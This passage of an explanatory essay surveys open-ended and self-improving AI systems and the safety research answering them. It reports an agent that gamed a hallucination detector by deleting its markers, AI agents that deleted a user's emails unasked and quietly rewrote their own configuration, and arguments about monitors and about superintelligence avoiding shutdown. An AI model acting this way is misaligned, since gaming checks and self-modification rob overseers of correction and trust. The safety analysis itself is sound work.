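AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends FunSearch from single functions to whole programs. Gemini language models receive earlier programs with their scores and propose edits, and automatic evaluators test the results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires when applied twice. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. People chose the problems and wrote the evaluators, so AlphaEvolve did much more to broaden the search for solutions than the search for new problems.

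The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and the code that directs it. The algorithm picks an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies its failures and rewrites its own code, and a coding benchmark then scores the new version. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it does worse than its parent, because a poor agent may lead to a better one.

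After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Runs that kept only the latest agent did worse, which supports the idea of preserving many starting points. The system again judged agents on a fixed benchmark, and the agents could not rewrite the procedure that managed the archive. A separate experiment showed the danger of optimizing for a proxy. An agent was supposed to stop inventing the results of tools it had not used, but it got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

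The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners, comes closer to choosing its own questions. Given a broad area of machine learning, it proposes ideas, searches the literature for similar work, runs experiments and writes a paper, which an automated reviewer then scores. Chris Lu and colleagues described the system in *Nature* in 2026. In a test with human reviewers, the team picked three of the system's papers and submitted them to a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, which was high enough for acceptance, but the team withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than main conferences do, and because the team chose which papers to submit, the test makes the system's typical paper look better than it was.

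The published accounts of these three systems do not include a test of the 2024 paper's novelty and learnability conditions. Rising scores do not show that a system meets them, as the cap-set example illustrates, and neither does a single accepted paper, because the conditions apply to a sequence. One could test the Darwin Gödel Machine by showing people or a prediction algorithm its archive up to various rounds and having them predict the abilities of later agents.

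### Do foundation models know what people find interesting?

Evaluators like AlphaEvolve's exist only where someone can say in advance what counts as success. Elsewhere, the program depends on the model's sense of what is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this sense on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points and whose raters were strongly confident. A proxy observer would similarly have to sort machine-written ideas.

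The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. The models' confidence intervals extend roughly ten points in either direction, so 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

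The human figure somewhat overstates how well people do. Replying to readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of its authors granted that a fairer comparison is between models and pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. The models had no such discussion, and before theirs, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time.

That last number is a problem for the premise, because if experts in one field barely agree on which proposals are better, humans may not share much of a sense of interestingness for a model to capture. The paper's definition allows for this, since each observer may choose a different loss, but someone then has to decide whose interests the proxy should represent. TASTE also covers only judgments of safety proposals, so it doesn't measure how well models recognize a promising theorem or an interesting game.

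Other tests suggest that models are better at designing research than at choosing it. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight fixed AI research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The test measured how much computing the experiments needed to reach a given score. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead. He suspects that the test may measure experimental design more than taste and that some leakage may have affected Astra's score, but he doubts that a lack of research taste will hold back self-improving AI.

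*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that, in political science, the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, and compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches. This is an awkward test for open-endedness because an excellent idea that nobody else had would count as a miss.

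Weak taste may matter less when there is a good measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents propose training methods and test them against benchmarks for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas did not help. But people chose the faults and the benchmarks, so the experiment is stronger evidence that AI can search for methods than that it can choose goals.

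### From position paper to company

Hughes extended the program in his 2025 talk. According to Air Street Press, he proposed a "Popperian AI", named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories must be open to refutation. Language models would propose theories that could be proved wrong, write experiments to test them, and use the results to improve themselves. He cited AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the AI Scientist as signs that this had begun. He also repeated the claim that language models already contain a model of what humans find interesting. The tests of research taste cast doubt on that claim a year later.

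Rocktäschel, another of the paper's authors, left DeepMind and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence with Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reports that the company announced its plans in May 2026, with fewer than 30 staff and a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, Google's venture capital arm, and Greycroft led the funding round, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part.

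Recursive's announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, makes the link to the 2024 paper explicit by saying that the fastest path to superintelligence is through self-improving AI and "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". The company plans to start with AI that improves AI and then move to other sciences. That order makes sense given the evidence on taste, because AI research offers many scores that a computer can check, while other sciences will more often require judgment about which questions are worth an experiment.

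The company has also moved away from the paper on the role of humans. Hughes and colleagues put human observers at the center, whereas Tech.eu describes Recursive as betting on AI that improves by analyzing its own performance without human intervention. In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, Socher says that Recursive's research system can already "outperform years of human optimization". AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine also optimize well, but success at optimization would not by itself show that the system can keep finding new problems worth solving.

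## What does the paper say about safety, and how have safety researchers answered?

A system whose purpose is to surprise people is hard to check for safety in advance. Hughes and colleagues accept this in their section on risk, and they call solutions to the problems they list "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system worth building. They also regard these as ordinary research problems, because a system that nobody can understand or steer is of little use as well as dangerous. The right safeguards may depend on how a system works, so they want researchers to develop the two together.

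### Creativity and control

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* credits the idea that open-endedness brings its own dangers to an earlier paper from Uber's AI laboratory, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020). The earlier paper distinguishes between what the experimenter wants (the *ideal objective*), the pressure that drives the search (the *explicit incentives*) and what the resulting agents pursue (the *agent incentives*). In most machine learning, the explicit incentive translates the ideal objective almost directly. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to creativity, so the designer's role is closer to regulating an economy than to designing a product.

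Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution. Evolution explicitly rewards only survival and reproduction, yet it produced intelligent humans, who then invented birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues partly welcome this departure from evolution's incentive, because people who cared only about reproducing would have little time for justice or creativity. Safety researchers, however, usually want an AI's aims to stay close to its designer's.

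The 2020 paper makes few confident recommendations but proposes useful experiments. In one, researchers would run a search for a fixed time, copy it, and continue the copies with different random seeds to see how far the results diverge. In another, an algorithm would have to find as many new robot behaviors as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall.

### Five areas of risk

Hughes and colleagues organize their own list by the ways in which people and AI systems create knowledge and pass it on.

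An open-ended system could discover something with harmful uses, and the danger grows if it can act on its discoveries immediately. It might also learn the wrong goal or exploit a loophole in the goal it has. Hughes and colleagues treat open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and suggest borrowing two methods from reinforcement learning. Safe exploration keeps an agent away from dangerous actions while it learns, and impact regularization penalizes large side effects. Both methods need a way to recognize a dangerous action or side effect, which is harder when the actions are new.

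People cannot provide informed oversight of a system if they do not understand what it produces. One remedy is automated interpretability, in which AI helps explain how other AI works internally, though the explanations would have to keep pace with the system. The other is to prefer systems designed to explain themselves or to teach the observer.

**Humans guiding AI.** Even people who understand an open-ended system may find it hard to steer, because it often has no clear objective for them to change. In a field as broad as mathematics, it could end up pursuing obscure theorems. Hughes and colleagues suggest that human feedback could drive the search, and that the system should alert people to unexpected and important results. They say nobody yet knows how to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

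Society would have to adapt to new capabilities, which could damage the institutions that help people cooperate or set off feedback loops like the flash crashes of financial markets. The paper proposes governance that can change quickly in response to new artifacts. Governments would have to weigh the value of waiting for more information against the risk that a harmful technology becomes entrenched.

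The parts of a combined human-AI system can interact badly even if each part is safe. Two systems that are each open-ended on their own might stop each other from being open-ended, which would leave society less able to respond to new problems. Since some failures may be impossible to foresee, Hughes and colleagues want safety arrangements that grow stronger each time one happens. This can work only for failures that people can recover from.

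### Do usefulness and oversight go together?

The paper's most distinctive safety claim follows from its definition of open-endedness, under which a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from it. Developers who want to keep a system open-ended for humans therefore have a practical reason to build one that teaches people, even if they care little about safety, and that teaching also makes oversight possible.

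But the claim does not rule out harmful artifacts. A system could design ever deadlier viruses, explain each one clearly, and still be novel and learnable for a biologist. The clear explanations would make the system more dangerous, because more people could use the designs.

Developers can also choose another observer. Hughes and colleagues think an ASI with fewer memory limits might still judge itself open-ended long after humans no longer did, and they conclude that human observers must come first for safety. But this is a recommendation, and the definition doesn't require it. A company that wants AI to improve itself without human intervention, as Recursive Superintelligence does, might not mind if its system stopped being open-ended for humans.

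Learnability also demands less than understanding. The observer's prediction of each future artifact must keep improving, but the observer doesn't have to keep up with the system. A variant of the earlier random walk, again not from the paper, makes this clear. Let the steps grow larger, so that step k has variance 2k − 1. For the same observer, the expected squared error on value T after t values is

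ℓ(t,T) = T² − t².

This rises with T and falls with t, so the walk meets both conditions. But the error on the next value is 2t + 1, which is 21 after ten values and 201 after a hundred, so the observer's next-value predictions keep getting worse even though it never stops learning. Useful oversight would need some limit on how surprising the next artifact can be, and the definition doesn't include one.

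### What people have learned from Go and chess programs

Go provides unusually good evidence on whether people learn from superhuman systems, because records of professional games go back long before AlphaGo. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used the superhuman program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. The quality of human moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose substantially after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

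Players also began to depart from previously recorded sequences earlier in the game. Before the new programs, the move that departed from them was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the quality of these novel moves rose by 1.11 points and that of other moves by 0.60, so novel moves were still 0.09 points worse.

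Memorization doesn't fully explain the improvement. Quality also rose among the roughly 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among moves 21 to 50, where nearly every game had already diverged from the recorded sequences. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI made players more inventive and whether that inventiveness made them better. The review *Computers and chess masters* strengthens the case that AI caused the improvement by describing a natural experiment in the Korean army. Go players there who had no access to the new software did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports that the gains in another study leveled off at about two percentage points in less than two years.

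Go programs remain far ahead of human players. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Hughes and colleagues cite the Go study as evidence that people can improve their win rate against AlphaGo by learning from it, but the study analyzed games between human professionals. It shows that people can learn useful things from a superhuman system, which is easier than keeping up with one.

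Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people a machine's concepts directly. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for chess concepts, defined as patterns of activity that distinguish the line of play it chose from the lines it rejected. They kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero had not learned but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Many of those may have been removed because the earlier version had already learned them, rather than because they were too hard. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder by keeping only concepts that fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

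Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were only four participants. They also note that the lessons may partly have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. A comparison group that practiced on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped test this.

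The result is encouraging for teaching but provides less evidence about oversight. The researchers counted a puzzle as solved when the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, but an overseer also has to notice when the machine is wrong. They also found the concepts hard to put into words, so the players may have learned to apply ideas that nobody could state precisely.

### When a safety check goes out of date

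The fullest published answer on safety is *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, by Sheth, Wehner and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. They released it as a preprint in February 2025, and ICML published it in 2026. They adopt the 2024 paper's definition of open-endedness. They also write that Hughes and colleagues and Ecoffet and colleagues "briefly raised" safety concerns. This is fair to Hughes and colleagues, but Ecoffet and colleagues' paper is entirely about safety.

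Their central argument is that developers usually test a finished model, while an open-ended system keeps changing after the test. To express this, they let h(A) be the harm that artifact A does and Mₜ be what the observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is then

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ],

and an artifact is acceptably safe if its risk is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails if, for some t < t′ < t*,

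Rₜ(Aₜ′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aₜ*) > ε.

In words, one artifact passes but a later one is too risky.

The warning is sound, but the formula doesn't quite express it. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so an observer who approves the first artifact can already see that the later one is too dangerous, and could stop the system before then. The more worrying case is an artifact that seems safe at time t but later does serious harm: Rₜ(Aₜ*) ≤ ε but h(Aₜ*) > ε. A better formula would compare the early estimate with the actual harm, h, or with a later estimate.

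Sheth and colleagues list seven kinds of risk. Open-ended systems are unpredictable, hard to control without limiting their creativity, and liable to drift from human values. Their results are difficult to reproduce or trace to a cause. The systems can also waste resources (FunSearch took about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing bins), and they could produce new things faster than society can absorb them. The seventh risk is that designers will trade safety for speed and novelty without saying so.

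Sheth and colleagues draw some of their evidence from OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's accounts and files. One OpenClaw agent started deleting a user's emails after it ran short of working memory and discarded an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks. The nightly job is a good example of a system changing until an earlier check no longer covers it. The email deletion was a memory failure during an ordinary task, and it could happen in a system that doesn't search for novelty. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that many of the risks they describe also affect systems that are only partly open-ended.

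### Does novelty make harm unpredictable?

The paper tries to derive unpredictability from its definition of open-endedness. In that definition, novelty means that for any artifact, some later one has a higher expected loss. The paper assumes that a lower loss goes with a higher probability under the observer's model, and infers that the later artifact has a lower *expected* probability.

That inference fails, as a small check shows. The check is not in their paper. It uses log loss, the same negative logarithm of a probability as in pretraining loss:

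| Probability given to the actual artifact | Expected loss | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 seven times in ten, otherwise 0.01 | 1.39 | 0.70 |

The second case has twice the loss but a higher mean probability, because log loss penalizes a few bad misses so heavily that they outweigh many good predictions. Sheth and colleagues could repair the argument by using the average *logarithm* of the probability, which falls whenever log loss rises. A simple average would also hide a danger, since a system that usually does what people expect but occasionally surprises them greatly may be harder to guard against than one that is always somewhat surprising.

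A larger gap in the argument is that unpredictable artifacts do not necessarily cause unpredictable harm. If a program can only write proofs to a file, people may be unable to guess its next theorem but can still be fairly confident that the program itself will not damage anything. Even a perfectly predictable weapon is dangerous. To argue that novelty creates risk, one has to show that the features people cannot predict determine the harm. Whether they do depends on what the system makes and what it can do in the world.

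Sheth and colleagues also describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their evidence is that OpenClaw reportedly gained 300,000 users within 60 days and its registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in that registry. This shows that capability can grow faster than security, but doesn't prove that the trade-off is necessary. A trade-off is unavoidable only for a system that already makes the best possible use of its resources. Faster automated checks could let a badly monitored system produce more artifacts with less risk, and Sheth and colleagues recommend better oversight of this kind.

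### Proposals and replies

Their proposals fall into four groups:

- **Oversight:** Cheap automated monitors would screen every artifact and pass suspicious ones to more capable judges, including people. The monitors would evolve with the system.
- **Constraints:** Developers would keep exploration close to behavior they know to be safe, or set a budget for how complex or novel each new artifact may be.
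- **Alignment:** Developers would update the signals that teach a system human values as it acquires new abilities.
- **Evaluation:** Benchmarks would change along with the system, and testers would try to provoke failures in the whole process as well as in a single model.

They also call for mandatory audits of sufficiently capable systems and for companies to assess catastrophic risks with outside parties.

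The novelty budget seems especially useful because it could limit surprise, which the definition of open-endedness does not. Evolving monitors are more problematic. Sheth and colleagues suggest that the overseers might themselves be open-ended, but then their argument applies to the overseers too, and checking them once would not show how they will judge later. Exploring only close to behavior known to be safe has a similar weakness, since someone has to certify each extension of the safe region.

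Sheth and colleagues answer three opposing views. One is that groups of open-ended agents will learn to cooperate by themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in a controlled setting may not last elsewhere and can amplify failures. A second is that open-ended methods can make AI more robust, for instance by generating varied attacks on a model during training. They agree, but say the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. Clune, who co-wrote the 2020 paper and now works at Recursive, takes a position close to this second view in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He considers self-improving AI inevitable and thinks open-ended algorithms could help make its development safer.

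The third objection is that safety rules may be impossible to enforce or may slow valuable research. Sheth and colleagues reply that they do not want to constrain development broadly. But in their position statement they write that the risks must be addressed "before further development", while in their title they ask only that safety come before *deployment*. The weaker demand is easier to defend, since some of the evidence they want can come only from building and studying such systems under containment.

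### Can culture contain self-improvement?

Hughes has since offered a more optimistic argument. According to Air Street Press, he said in his 2025 talk that human societies already manage a safe form of recursive intelligence, because they surround each new generation with education, institutions and norms. People do not fear raising children who may become more capable than they are. On this view, open-ended AI that takes part in human culture may be safer than brittle tools isolated in laboratories. Air Street Press adds that this would require visibility, control and aligned incentives, none of which anyone can guarantee today.

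The comparison with children is helpful in one respect, because it treats safety as something a society keeps working at, which suits a system that outgrows its tests. But children grow up over many years, have bodies and needs much like their parents', and cannot copy themselves or rewrite their own brains. Institutions have had time to adjust to children, and it is unclear whether they could adjust to a machine that improves much faster.

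Kenneth Stanley, whose work on open-endedness Hughes and colleagues draw on, debated Liron Shapira on Shapira's podcast, *Doom Debates*. They debated open-endedness in general, not the 2024 paper. Shapira expects a superintelligence to be an extremely powerful optimizer. Many people who share that view also accept *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down.

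Stanley rejects this picture. He thinks a superintelligence will follow many interests instead of pursuing a fixed objective, and that enslaving humanity for the sake of one interest would sacrifice too much of the others. He also thinks no amount of intelligence can foresee the whole path of future technology, so even a superintelligence would have to experiment and build on what it found. Shapira disagrees, and thinks a superintelligence in the early 1800s could have skipped vacuum tubes and built modern electronic computers at the first attempt. Stanley still considers open-ended AI dangerous, but in a different way that people overlook when they think only about optimizers.

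His argument gives some reason to doubt that such a system would sacrifice everything to a single aim, but it doesn't remove the worry about resources. Experiments need energy, materials and time, and a switched-off system cannot explore. If Stanley is right that even a superintelligence cannot skip the experiments, it may seek more resources than Shapira's planner would. A system's many interests would protect people only if their welfare were among those interests, or if harming them interfered with the others. Stanley tentatively suggested that humans should have to approve a superintelligence's biggest decisions, which would give them some say in how many resources it uses.
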